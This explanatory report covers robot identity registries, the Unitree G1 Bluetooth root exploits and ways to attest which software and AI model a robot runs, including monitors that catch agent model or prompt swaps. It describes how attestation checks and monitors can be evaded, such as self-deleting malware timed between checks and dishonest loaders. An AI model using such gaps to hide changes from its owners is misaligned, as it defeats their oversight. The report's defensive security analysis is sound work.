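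None of these accounts mentions a cryptographic key in the robot, a certificate, or a hash of the installed control model. The specification's full text might require more. But over 100 companies would need new hardware or factory procedures to put a key in every robot, so the officials who explained the code segment by segment would probably have mentioned it. Guangming Daily reports that standards for identity recognition, product certification and geofencing are still to come, and one of these could introduce a key.

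The code alone cannot identify the control model, because the code must stay the same for the robot's whole life, while an owner might replace the model every month. The platform's record could list the current model, but somebody would have to update the entry, and the registry would need a signed measurement from the robot to confirm it. The rule on replacement parts may not help, because as 周 describes it, the rule covers components, and a control model is a file. India's drone permits have a similar gap.

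One of the scheme's main purposes is to help establish the cause of accidents. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, told Xinhua that without real-time, trustworthy data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defect after an accident. An investigator can use the code to find the manufacturer and the service history, but not to determine whether the robot was running the manufacturer's model at the time of the accident.

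### Whether makers have to register

Xinhua describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but Guangming Daily reported a few days later that only group standards existed so far and that officials were still drafting mandatory national standards. In China, industry bodies issue group standards, and companies adopt them voluntarily.

The specification says that every humanoid must have a code, but the specification itself was voluntary when the platform opened. More than 30 leading humanoid companies and a group of cities including Beijing and Wuhan signed agreements to apply it, which gives it practical force in those places. A small manufacturer that hadn't signed could probably have sold an uncoded robot in June 2026 without breaking the law. Such sales should become illegal under the mandatory standards if those standards keep the rule.

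Unitree has done more than was required. According to 周, all its machines had codes connected to the platform by June. That August, a researcher showed that such a code reveals little about who controls the robot.

### How strangers could get a G1's key

The G1 is a Unitree humanoid that weighs about 40 kilograms and costs around $20,000. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed: Unauthenticated Root RCE on Any Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Within Bluetooth Range* (title as given in Novel Bits, *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots*, 2026). Root access is full control of a computer, and remote code execution (RCE) means running one's own program on it from a distance.

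The write-up describes two flaws, listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640. Either could give an attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's motors, camera and speaker. Laflamme reproduced them on four robots, and they affect firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). The title's "any Unitree G1" is slightly broader than the official entries, which cover the G1 EDU, sold by Unitree as a separate model. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmation that the flaws affect other Unitree robots.

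CVE-2026-76640 concerns the Bluetooth connection owners use to set up the robot from a phone. The phone needs a 128-bit key before the robot will accept commands such as joining a Wi-Fi network. The robot sends an encrypted copy of this key to any nearby device that requests it. Only Unitree's cloud service can decrypt the copy, so the phone app forwards it there and receives the decrypted key.

The cloud service checked that a request for a key came from a valid Unitree account, which anyone could open for free, but not that the account belonged to the robot's owner. The design could have been sound if the service had released keys only to owners. An earlier flaw in Shark's cloud service for its vacuums was much the same, except that the stranger presented a vacuum's certificate instead of a user account.

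Some coverage made the attack sound even easier. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reported that a registered user needed only the robot's serial number. The passages from Laflamme in Paganini (2026), *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, instead describe the app sending the encrypted key, which someone first had to get from the robot over Bluetooth. The difference affects estimates of how many robots were at risk, because a serial number can come from a photograph or a shipping label. In both versions, the cloud service released a secret in return for information that wasn't secret.

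### Other design errors

The same key also protected the connection that the G1 uses to set up live video and data links. Someone who obtained it for Bluetooth could therefore use it there too. Engineers normally avoid this by deriving a separate key for each purpose from a master key K, for instance with HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key as well as a message:

K_bluetooth = HMAC(K, "bluetooth") and K_video = HMAC(K, "video").

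Someone who learns K_bluetooth can't derive K_video from it. This would have limited the damage only if the cloud service released K_bluetooth and withheld K.

The key alone didn't give an attacker root access. The last step exploited a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software, of a kind programmers have known about for decades. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the official entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classes the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its severity at 7.7 out of 10.

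The other flaw began with the G1's chatbot, which barely checked the file names of uploaded documents. An attacker on the robot's network could therefore place a file in a folder whose contents another program ran as root. That program relied on a file's location to establish that Unitree had put it there, but a signature on each script would have been much better evidence. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates this flaw higher, at 8.7, and adds that the robot kept a fixed key in a file that every program on it could read.

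Laflamme warned that an attacker with root access could spy through the camera and microphone, replace the onboard AI models, tamper with the movement software, or disable collision detection. By Laflamme's account, the G1 lacks the protection that a separate safety controller gives the Universal Robots arm. The robot's 29-character code would still scan correctly after such tampering.

A compromised G1 could attack another within Bluetooth range. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so it is unknown how far an infection could have spread through a warehouse or campus.

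### Unitree's response

Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May, and Unitree began checking ownership in July, before the write-up appeared. Unitree paid $5,000 in rewards, a total that later rose to $6,700. Laflamme described the collaboration as close to ideal, according to Paganini.

Fixing the robots themselves took longer. In early September, Хакер reported that it was unclear whether owners could get the firmware patches. By December, Modern Robotics & A.I. had reported that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked this.

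The ownership check also doesn't invalidate keys that people had already obtained. The Hacker News noted that the attack still worked in August for someone who had the key material or an account linked to the robot. A former employee or previous owner might have either. Unlinking an old account, as China's specification requires before recycling, wouldn't stop someone with a copied key, so Unitree would have to replace the key in the robot.

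In February, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) described a weakness in how Unitree protected firmware updates across all its current products. The updates were encrypted, but outsiders could get the material needed to decrypt them and then alter an update that a robot would trust. At the time, nobody had publicly documented a way to deliver an altered update to a robot. Encryption was the wrong main defence because an owner needs to know that an update came from Unitree, and a signature proves that even if everyone can read the file.

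### The shared key of 2025

Unitree's earlier Bluetooth protection was weaker still. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw that gave attackers root access to the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. An attack using the flaw could also spread from robot to robot.

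Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports, from an analysis by Alias Robotics, that all G1 units and several other Unitree models had the same built-in encryption key. Once someone had extracted it from one robot, everyone who read about it had the key to thousands. The robot did little more to check a new connection than look for the word "unitree", according to TechRadar's *Calm down everyone*.

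In their December 2025 conference talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao described an earlier flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

Unitree handled the 2026 report much better than at least one in 2025. In the 2025 case, Unitree stopped replying to the Alias Robotics team after an initial exchange about its findings, according to *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026). The key had apparently improved too, since by 2026 the cloud service was returning one associated with a particular robot. That should have limited a thief to one robot per stolen key, but while the service gave keys to anyone with an account, a thief could get another key by sending another request.

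### Identifiers and credentials

An identifier distinguishes one robot from all the others. It can be public, which makes it more useful because inspectors, repairers and injured pedestrians all need to read it. A credential is a secret that lets a robot prove the identifier is its own. Every robot needs a different credential, or a thief who extracts the secret from one robot can impersonate them all.

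Identifiers and credentials also differ in how long they should last. China's specification requires a code that nobody can change, which suits an identifier because a repair record from 2026 should still lead to the same robot in 2032. A credential needs to be replaceable because someone may steal it.

| | Different in every robot? | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| China's 29-character code | Yes | Anyone who scans it |
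| Unitree's Bluetooth key in 2025 | No | Anyone who extracts it from one robot or finds it online |
| Unitree's Bluetooth key in 2026, before the July fix | Apparently | Anyone with a free account and the encrypted copy from the robot |
| A private key made and kept in a security chip | Yes | Only someone who defeats the chip's protection |

Without a credential, the code can't stop one robot from being passed off as another. Suppose a dealer ignores the ban and refurbishes a scrapped humanoid. The registry lists its code as retired, so the dealer prints the code of a working robot of the same model and sticks it over the old one. A buyer who scans it sees a valid entry. People can detect the fraud only if they notice the same code in two places or compare the sticker with a number inside the machine.

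The registry could prevent this by storing a public key beside each code. An inspector's phone would scan the code and send the robot a nonce, and the robot would sign both. The phone would accept the robot only if

code is registered AND Verify(public key registered for that code, code + nonce, s) = yes.

The dealer's robot would fail because it lacks the other robot's private key. If a repairer replaced the board that held the key, the registry would need the new public key. The specification already requires repairers to link the code to the robot again after replacing an important part, so that would be a natural time to register the new public key.

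The hardware need not be expensive. Quarkslab's *Black box probing* examined the MJA1, a security chip from the electronics company Xiaomi. Each unit has its own private key and certificate. The researchers were looking for a device that cost less than €50 to €100, and found two containing the chip for the price of one. A similar chip would presumably add little to the price of a $20,000 humanoid. Giving keys to the 28,000 robots that already have codes may be harder, because some may have nowhere safe to store them.

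A certificate might also make the codes more acceptable abroad. Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute hopes the system will support mutual recognition between countries. Biometric Update doubts that foreign governments would accept a scheme that gives the Chinese state continuous access to robots' data. Those governments have some reason for concern, since the Alias Robotics team found the G1 sending status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. But a foreign inspector could verify a certificate using only the manufacturer's public key, without the robot sending any data to China.

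Even a well-protected credential would not solve the G1's main problem. An intruder with root access could have the chip sign each nonce. The inspector would correctly identify the robot as the registered G1 but learn nothing about the control model the intruder had installed.

### A South Korean plan to add permissions

In October 2026 the South Korean security company RaonSecure announced a government-backed project to give robots permissions as well as identities. According to Biometric Update's *RaonSecure extends digital identity technology to robots and AI systems*, the planned framework would manage identities, permissions, delegated authority and records of activity. A robot would verify its identity and permissions before each task, and the system could automatically block a command that exceeded those permissions.

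RaonSecure wants to build this on decentralized identifiers, which it already uses in South Korea's national mobile ID system. A decentralized identifier is a name linked to a public key, and its holder proves control by signing with the private key. A checker can then verify the signature without contacting the name's issuer each time. Unlike China's code, this design includes a credential from the start.

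Delegated authority means that one party passes on some of its own rights. On the warehouse arm, a site manager with authority for lifts of up to 120 newtons might delegate 80 to the scheduling software. If the software then issued a permit for 100, the arm should accept only

min(120, 80, 100) = 80 newtons.

To apply this rule, the arm has to check every signature and limit in the chain, back to someone it already trusts. If it checked only the last permit, the scheduler could give itself more force than the manager allowed.

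The Ministry of Science and ICT and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency support the project, and its partners include four companies and two universities. RaonSecure plans to test it in smart factories and autonomous manufacturing before looking at logistics, healthcare and defence. The project is also supposed to address risks in AI models, but the announced framework doesn't include measuring the model a robot is running.

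The tests should also show where the blocking happens. If the permission check runs on the same computer as the control model, an intruder with the access Laflamme had on the G1 could remove it.

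## Checking software while the robot is running

The Bluetooth attack on the Unitree G1 is an example of the time-of-check gap. Attestation at start-up would not have caught it, because the attack exploited a memory error in a program that was already running. The program's file didn't have to change, so its hash would still have matched.

An intruder can use the gap to replace the program and restore the original before the next check, or can leave the code unchanged and make it run in the wrong order or with the wrong numbers. Researchers have built prototype defenses against both attacks, mostly for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors that run motors and sensors.

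### Malware that deletes itself

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on sensors that measure a city's energy use. Malware reports false readings between checks and restores the genuine program just before the next check. Checking at unpredictable times doesn't help, because each check starts with a request over the network, and the malware can delete itself when the request arrives. The same attack could work on a microcontroller in a robot's joint.

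The device could check itself so often that no malware had time to come and go. If a check takes C_check processor cycles and the device does C_app cycles of useful work between checks, the share of time left for useful work is

C_app / (C_app + C_check).

Suppose the fastest malware needs a million cycles to get in, do its job and delete itself. C_app must then stay below a million cycles. Checking 4 kilobytes of program memory takes about 3.6 million cycles, so useful work gets less than 1 / 4.6, or 22%, of the processor's time. Malware that only had to switch one output, for instance to release a brake, might need far fewer cycles, which would leave even less time for useful work.

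Their alternative, RATA, adds a small circuit that watches for writes to program memory and records when the last one happened. No software can alter this record, and the device includes it in every attestation. The verifier accepts the device only if

program memory matches the approved version AND last change < t₀,

where t₀ is the start of the period the verifier wants to cover. Malware that deletes itself has to write to memory to do so, which updates the record.

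Many microcontrollers have no secure clock, so a second version stores the verifier's challenges instead of times. The circuit stores a new challenge only if memory has changed since the previous check. Suppose the verifier sends challenge 17 on Monday, 18 on Tuesday and 19 on Wednesday. If Wednesday's attestation still contains 17, memory has not changed since Monday's check. If it contains 19, memory changed after Tuesday's check.

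The researchers built RATA on an open version of the MSP430, a common low-end microcontroller, and used a computer to prove that the circuit follows its specification. RATA also makes checks faster, because the device usually signs only the short record instead of all its program memory. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that with 8 kilobytes of program memory, a check takes about 50 milliseconds instead of a second.

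A restart also updates the record, replacing any earlier entry. An owner who switches the arm off every evening should therefore run a last check before doing so. RATA covers only program memory, so an attack that changes the program's data does not appear in the record.

### One movement, step by step

*OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018) shows such an attack on a robot arm's control program. The program receives a command from a remote controller, reads a sensor to check whether the arm is ready, then carries out the command. The code that reads the sensor has a common bug. It has room for 128 bytes but accepts more, and the extra bytes overwrite the stored command. An attacker who has tampered with the sensor can therefore replace the command or change only its numbers. On the warehouse arm, a lift at 80 newtons could become a lift at 200. The approved code would be unchanged, and the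 arm would report success.

OAT attests one operation at a time. For a lift, it works as follows.

1. The programmer marks where the lift begins and ends in the code, and marks the command as critical data. The compiler, which translates the code for the processor, adds the variables that decide which branch the program takes.
2. The compiler inserts short reporting instructions into the program.
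3. During the lift, these instructions report each yes-or-no branch to a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a single bit. If the program calculates where to jump next, they report the address.
4. When a function finishes, the program returns to the place that called it. The TEE adds each return address to a running hash: new H = Hash(old H + return address).
5. The TEE keeps a copy of each critical value the program stores. When the program reads the value back, the TEE compares it with the copy.
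6. At the end, the TEE signs the branches, the addresses, the final hash, the result of the comparisons and the verifier's nonce.
7. The verifier follows the reported branches through a map of all the routes the code permits and calculates what the hash should be. It accepts the lift if the route is on the map, the hashes match and no critical value changed unexpectedly.

The altered force would fail at step 5 because the TEE's copy still contains 80. Step 4 is for a different attack, return-oriented programming, in which an attacker overwrites return addresses to string together pieces of the program's own code.

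An earlier system, C-FLAT, sent only one hash for the whole route, and the verifier had to look it up in a list of hashes calculated in advance. A loop that makes three yes-or-no choices and runs 20 times has 2⁶⁰ possible routes, about a billion billion, so no such list can be complete. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) reports that most recent systems send the full record instead. OAT sends much less data because it records branches and addresses but hashes returns. In a test with a syringe pump, the 488 branches took 61 bytes and one address took another 8. Recording the 1,946 returns instead of hashing them would have brought the total to 42,941 bytes.

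Sun and colleagues tested OAT on a HiKey development board with five programs, including the syringe pump and a rover controller. OAT slowed the operations by 2.7% on average, and the part inside the TEE used less than 10 kilobytes of memory. The researchers inserted bugs into the programs, then attacked them by overwriting a function's address, corrupting a critical variable and triggering an operation nobody had requested. OAT detected all three attacks, though the researchers acknowledge that the tests were simple.

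The prototype handles only programs that do one thing at a time. A robot using ROS 2, a popular framework in which many programs exchange messages, is far more complicated. OAT also assumes that the attacker can't modify the program's code, so it needs something like RATA underneath. The verifier took 1.9 seconds on average to check an operation that had already finished, so the arm would have lifted the crate before the check was complete.

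### A whole flight under deadlines

A drone may fly for an hour after a single command, so attesting each command covers little of what it does. Its software also has to meet strict deadlines. The main loop of ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot, runs 400 times a second, so each round has 2.5 milliseconds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, counted more than 3.1 million branches, jumps and returns per second during a test flight. Recording them all with existing methods added 522% to the running time, enough to stop the drone from flying.

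ARI therefore records only part of the program in detail. It divides the software into compartments that can't write to each other's memory except through controlled openings. Within critical compartments, such as the one that keeps the drone level, it records the full route the program takes. Elsewhere it records only the program's moves between compartments. It timestamps these moves because a correct command at the wrong moment can also destabilise a drone.

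The researchers tried three attacks on ArduCopter.

| Attack | Effect on the drone | Evidence in ARI's log |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming three out of four GPS messages, which the researchers simulated | Navigation commands come at irregular times, which can destabilise the drone | The start times of the navigation task |
| A message that sets a steering parameter to 500 | The drone crashes when it next turns | The new value and the part of the program that set it |
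| A malformed waypoint that exploits a bug the researchers had added | The motors switch off in flight | A move from the code that reads waypoints to the code that turns off the motors |

On a real quadcopter, ARI slowed the autopilot's 22 regular tasks by between 4% and 30%, and none exceeded its time limit. Memory use rose by about 4%. In a simulated one-hour flight with the same settings, ARI produced 0.65 gigabytes of records, which took a workstation more than ten minutes to check. Wang and colleagues compare ARI to an aircraft's flight recorder, and its records might likewise not be read until after the flight.

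Someone also has to choose the critical compartments. In a trial with 21 developers, nearly 94% of first attempts to pick a suitable built-in setting were correct. Most of the mistakes came from developers who had never worked with robotic vehicles. ARI needs the autopilot's source code, and adding ARI may mean certifying the drone again. It also can't confirm that someone has spoofed a sensor, because it covers only what the software did with the reading.

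### Checking the movement itself

A program can follow a permitted path through its code and still move the arm wrongly. Quarta and colleagues caused such an error on an ABB arm by halving one control value. If a program loads an altered value from its settings in the normal way, it follows the same path as before, and OAT would accept the value as legitimately stored.

Physics-based attestation checks a robot's software using evidence from the robot's movement. *PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) does this for a programmable logic controller, the type of industrial computer that runs many production lines and usually has no security chip. PAtt slightly changes the order of a robot arm's operations according to the contents of the controller's memory. The changes don't affect the product but show up in the sensor readings, so a verifier that knows the approved memory contents can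 check for the right order.

If the arm can place five parts in any order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. A controller with altered memory that picked one at random would match the expected order in 1 cycle out of 120 on average. If the expected order changed every cycle, the chance of matching it three times in a row would be about 1 in 1.7 million. An intruder who kept a copy of the original memory might do better by using it to calculate the right order.

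On a real controller driving a robot arm, PAtt was 97% accurate against the attacks its developers tried, which included false sensor readings. In a factory, false alarms matter as much as missed attacks. If false alarms stopped 1% of cycles, an arm that runs 1,000 cycles a day would stop ten times a day.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues presented a more direct check, *TAT*, in August 2026. They argue that attesting a program's execution path and data doesn't capture what an arm's motion means. TAT compares program events and joint measurements with the arm's intended motion path. On an open-source arm, it detected changes to various motion settings while adding at most 0.14% to running time and 2.30% to memory use. However, it requires somebody to know the intended motion path in advance.

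### Finding out in time

If a robot attests every T seconds and each check takes L seconds, an intruder's change can go unnoticed for up to

T + L.

With 10 seconds between attestations (T) and 0.5 seconds for each check (L), the total is 10.5 seconds. Halving the check time saves a quarter of a second, while halving the interval saves five seconds. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), which combines a simulated vehicle with measurements from real security hardware, found that the interval matters about as much as the delay in reaching a decision. An operator can also shorten the interval without replacing hardware.

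The study treats an attestation as useful only if the software is intact, the evidence is recent and the result arrives before a physical deadline, which depends on the vehicle's movement. A car 45 metres from a junction reaches it in three seconds at 15 metres per second but in 1.8 seconds at 25, so a two-second check finishes in time only at the lower speed.

Checks on the device are faster. Control-flow integrity compares each jump in the program with the permitted ones and can stop the program immediately, but it gives a remote verifier no evidence of the route that led to the attack, as *RAP TRACK* explains. *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines on-device and remote checks for drones and other robotic vehicles. The vehicle does a partial check that needs little computation as it runs, and a remote verifier does the complete one. In the paper's tests, this kept within the autopilots'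 time limits and slowed operations less than earlier methods did.

An intruder who controls the robot could withhold the evidence. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* describes newer designs that interrupt the program and send the record without relying on the program to do it. The warehouse arm can stay still when an attestation is missing, but a drone can't stop so easily in mid-air. The usual response to an attack is to crash the program. In *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Li, Wang and Zhang object that this may also crash a machine that needs constant control. Their system, Gecko, tries to recover from the attack instead.

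Hardware is another obstacle, because RATA needs a circuit that ordinary microcontrollers don't have. *RunPBA* (2025) uses features already present in some commercial microcontrollers, and *HPCCFA* (2026) uses the counters that processors already keep to measure performance. These approaches could make attestation during operation practical on ordinary robots, although most of the work is still at the prototype stage.

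### Why neural networks are harder

All the methods that follow a program's route depend on the route meaning something. In hand-written code, it often does:

if a person is near, use the slow speed; otherwise, use the fast speed.

The record stores this choice as one bit. An engineer can test both branches, and an investigator can compare the bit with the floor scanner's data on where people were.

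A neural network makes the same choice with arithmetic. Suppose that a very small network estimates the probability p that a person is near, and sets the speed in metres per second to

v = 0.5 − 0.45 × p.

If p is 0.9, the arm moves at about 0.1 metres per second. If an unusual safety vest confuses the network and p comes out as 0.1, the arm moves towards the same person at about 0.46 metres per second. In both cases the processor does one multiplication and one subtraction, so the recorded route is identical. A real control model does billions of such operations, and the instructions are usually the same whatever the camera sees. Some networks switch between internal branches, but engineers generally can't say which branch is safe.

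Comparing data doesn't solve the problem either. OAT could in principle treat every weight, the numbers a network learns in training, as critical data. But each comparison took about 2 microseconds on the board that Sun and colleagues used. If a model has a billion weights and reads each one once per action, checking them would add about 34 minutes to every action. Hashing the weights as the arm loads them is much faster, but it doesn't detect changes made after loading. Even perfect protection would confirm only that the weights were the approved ones, so it wouldn't catch the mistake in the example, which the network makes with approved weights.

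Large networks also tend to run on graphics processors (GPUs), while most of these prototypes monitor an ordinary processor. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards attesting programs that run on both. Such attestation would help against an intruder who hijacks the code that runs the network, but not against a bad decision by the network itself.

TAT may have no independent source for the intended path, because a control model may plan a new one for every crate. If the path comes from the model being checked, an arm that followed a dangerous plan exactly would pass. The owner would have to judge the movement by its effects, such as how close the arm came to a person.

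These methods are still useful for the hand-written code around the model, which reads the cameras, passes on the instructions and sends commands to the motors. One line of that code might be

force sent to motors = min(force requested by model, 80).

OAT could attest that the arm ran this line after the model made its request and that nobody had changed the value 80. The owner would then have evidence that the software requested no more than 80 newtons, whatever the network's output.

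## Proving which AI model is loaded

A robot's owner can check which control model is loaded by having the robot's computer hash the weights file and having a security chip sign the hash. A safety controller limits the harm that a swapped model can do but doesn't detect the swap, so a collaborative arm could run the wrong model for weeks while staying within the controller's limits.

### From a file to a signature

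A security chip is far too small to hold a large model. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) has a set of registers instead, each the size of one hash. Software can't write whatever it likes into a register. It can only submit a measurement, and the chip then computes

new value = H(old value + measurement),

where H is the hash function and + joins the two values end to end. On the warehouse arm, the process would run as follows.

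1. During measured boot, the arm records its firmware, its operating system and the loader, the program that will load the model.
2. The loader reads the weights file, hashes it and sends the hash to the chip.
3. The chip updates a register using the formula above.
4. The chip signs the register values together with the verifier's nonce.
5. The verifier calculates what the registers should contain from its list of approved hashes, and compares.

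If the model's register starts at zero and the approved file has the hash A, the register should contain H(0 + A). Suppose an intruder loads another model, with hash B, and then reloads the approved one. The register now contains H(H(H(0 + A) + B) + A), which doesn't match. To restore the approved value without restarting the arm, the intruder would have to find a measurement that produces it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

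An authorised change of model also changes the register, so an owner who switches models between jobs needs an event log, which lists the measurements in order. The verifier can use the log to repeat the calculation and check the result against the signed register value. The log can be an ordinary file, because a doctored copy would produce a value that doesn't match.

Step 2 is the weak point because the chip accepts any number the loader submits, so a dishonest loader could submit A and load a different model. The verifier therefore has to check the loader's hash, from step 1, before relying on the model's. Even an honest loader can submit the wrong hash if it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, because someone could swap the file in between. The loader should hash the same bytes that it loads.

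### What hashing costs

If the arm's model has 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is 14 gigabytes, and a computer that hashes 2 gigabytes per second needs 7 seconds to hash it. That is acceptable at start-up. But if the model chooses ten movements a second, hashing the file before each one would take 70 times the tenth of a second available.

Signing is much faster. Duddu, Caulfield and He (*KNOX*, 2026) ran AI agents on a server with hardware protection and found that signing a hardware report took roughly 3 to 5 milliseconds. They hashed the weights only once, at the start. A robot with similar hardware could sign a new report before every lift, but each report would contain the hash from when the model was last loaded, not a hash of the weights now in memory.

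Checking a few parts of the model at a time is a possible compromise. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for language models on small devices. Arm TrustZone, a common trusted execution environment, has only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, so a 14-gigabyte model is at least 400 times too big for it. The system enlarges this memory and checks a few randomly chosen layers of the model at regular intervals. The vendor trains a watermark into the layers beforehand, so a layer's response to a secret input contains a hidden pattern.

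If an intruder has altered t of the model's M layers and each round checks k layers, the chance that r rounds all miss the altered ones is

[C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]ʳ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 32 layers, four checked per round and one altered, a single round misses the change 87.5% of the time. Fifty rounds all miss it about once in 800 attempts. An intruder who replaced every layer would fail the first round.

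The formula is valid only if altering a layer destroys its watermark. But the vendor wants the watermark to be robust, so it may well survive a small edit. The watermark is therefore better evidence of whose model is running than of whether anyone has edited it. Zhang and colleagues also monitor the model's memory for changes, but this depends on the operating system being uncompromised. An intruder with root access, like the one in the Unitree G1 attack, could have tampered with it.

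### One signature for the model and the action

An investigator who knows which model was loaded still doesn't know what the arm did with it. The arm can sign a record of each lift, but an intruder may have replaced the software that writes the record. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combined the two kinds of evidence by storing a measurement of the model in register 3 of a TPM. The TPM then signed its registers together with a nonce and the hash of an action's outcome. On the warehouse arm, one signature could cover the model's hash and an entry such as "crate 212 lifted at 78 newtons".

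| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state and a new nonce | Accepted |
| A different measurement in register 3, representing a swapped model | Valid signature, but the registers don't match |
| The first test's signature, replayed against a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
| The first test's signature, presented with a forged outcome | Rejected |

The last test covers someone attaching a genuine signature to a false account of the lift, which a model hash alone wouldn't stop. It doesn't cover an account that was already false when the chip signed it. If the recording software writes 78 newtons when the arm used 120, the chip will sign the hash of the wrong figure.

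Sokolov calls the experiment a feasibility demonstration. The TPM was an emulator running on a workstation, so no hardware protected its key. The action record was artificial, and a minimal program stood in for a full verifier. Sokolov also used a labelled stand-in value for register 3 instead of the hash of a real model. The emulator accepted this value just as it would have accepted a real hash.

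A follow-up that August, Sokolov's *AEP over RATS* (2026), used Veraison, an open-source verifier, though still with an emulated TPM. It reports that Veraison accepted the approved state and rejected both a changed outcome and a report with one altered byte. However, Veraison's standard TPM check never compared the nonce in the signed report with the one the verifier had sent. Sokolov didn't try a replay, but an old report from a robot in the approved state could have passed. An owner installing a ready-made verifier should test whether it rejects an old report.

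Even with real hardware, an investigator might be unable to reproduce the arm's decision. Many models choose their outputs partly at random. Sokolov explains that the signature links an outcome to a platform's state but doesn't prove that the model would produce it again. To repeat the decision, the investigator would also need the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator. The numerical software and hardware would have to match too, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

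### A proposed token for AI agents

An owner with robots from several makers needs a common format for these reports. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), an internet standard from 2025, provides one for devices in general but has no fields for AI models. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposed 13 such fields, which the standard calls claims. The last column of the table shows whether a robot could calculate each field's value from files it holds.

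| Claim | Contents | Measurable on the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| ai-model-id | The model's name | No, it is a label |
| ai-model-hash | Hash of the weights and architecture | Yes |
| model-arch-digest | Hash of the network's structure | Yes |
| input-policy-digest | Hash of the rules on what input the model may receive | Yes |
| ai-sbom-ref | A list of the software the agent depends on, or a link to it or hash of it | Partly |
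| training-data-id, training-geo-region | The training dataset and the countries it came from | No |
| dp-epsilon | A measure of how strongly training protected individuals' data | No |
| data-retention-policy | How long the agent keeps data | No |
| owner-id | The person or organisation responsible | No |
| capabilities, allowed-apis | The agent's functions and the online services it may call | No |
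| allowed-slice-types | The types of mobile-network service it may manage | No |

More than half the claims therefore need somebody to vouch for them. A chip can sign "trained on German and French data", but the signature only shows that the statement was in the token.

A robot may use several models, such as a language model that plans the job and a vision model that finds the crates. The draft gives each model a separate entry with a name and hash, and different owners can sign different entries. If one entry fails, the verifier must reject the whole attestation unless the owner's policy allows an exception. The draft also shows how a trusted layer below the agent can report the model's hash, so that the agent doesn't attest to itself.

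Messous and colleagues recommend hashing the model file instead of the weights in memory. This makes approval easier, because two computers may arrange the same weights differently in memory.

The draft has no official standing, because anyone can submit an internet draft and no working group had adopted this one. Version 01, dated 23 February 2026, expired on 27 August, and apparently no later version replaced it. The draft mentions prompts and tools only as possible future additions, and none of its claims covers a robot's force limit.

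### Checks without signatures

Sokolov's experiment used signatures but included only a few tests. Nguyen and Husain (2026) did much more testing in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, though without these signatures. They simulated eight organisations whose AI agents handled student records. Before an agent ran, a monitor compared its model, one of its tools and its system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with the approved versions.

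This check let the monitor stop every model swap, whereas nothing stopped any of them without it. The replacement was always GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the job it was given, so its behaviour didn't reveal the swap. An altered system prompt was easier to notice, because the agent's model refused to follow it in 27% of trials even without the check. With the check, the monitor stopped it every time.

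The comparisons were unsigned and ran in the same process as the agents. Comparing the model and the tool took 0.2 microseconds, whereas hashing a 14-gigabyte file would take about seven seconds, so the monitor can't have been hashing weights. It also had no access to the weights of some agents' models, such as GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI doesn't publish them. The simulation therefore shows that comparing the running model with the approved one is worthwhile, provided the monitor receives accurate information about what is running.

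Nguyen and Husain released a separate software package that does use signatures. An agent's identity token lists its approved model, tools and prompt hash, and each request includes a signed report of what the agent is running now. A hospital could use both to check a delivery company's robot at the door. But the robot's own computer would produce the report, and because the package has no hardware root of trust, an intruder who controlled that computer could sign a false one. The published results come from the simulation, not this package.

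### Security chips for robot computers

NVIDIA's Jetson computers, which run AI models on robots and other devices, already have many of the parts needed to prove which model is loaded. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes a trusted platform module (TPM) for the Jetson Thor and Orin series that runs as software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This saves the cost of a separate chip, but the TPM's security depends on the TEE, and an attacker who extracted the keys could forge attestations.

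NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* explains how to check what a Jetson has started. Register 0 covers the Jetson's own boot chain, and the firmware that starts the operating system fills other registers. An NVIDIA tool calculates the expected value of register 0 from the approved software. An owner can compare the values by hand or use an attestation system such as Keylime.

Jetson's measured boot covers bootloaders, firmware and the kernel (the core of the operating system). It doesn't cover the control model, so the robot's maker has to add it. Sokolov points to an existing way to do this, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can measure files as the system uses them.

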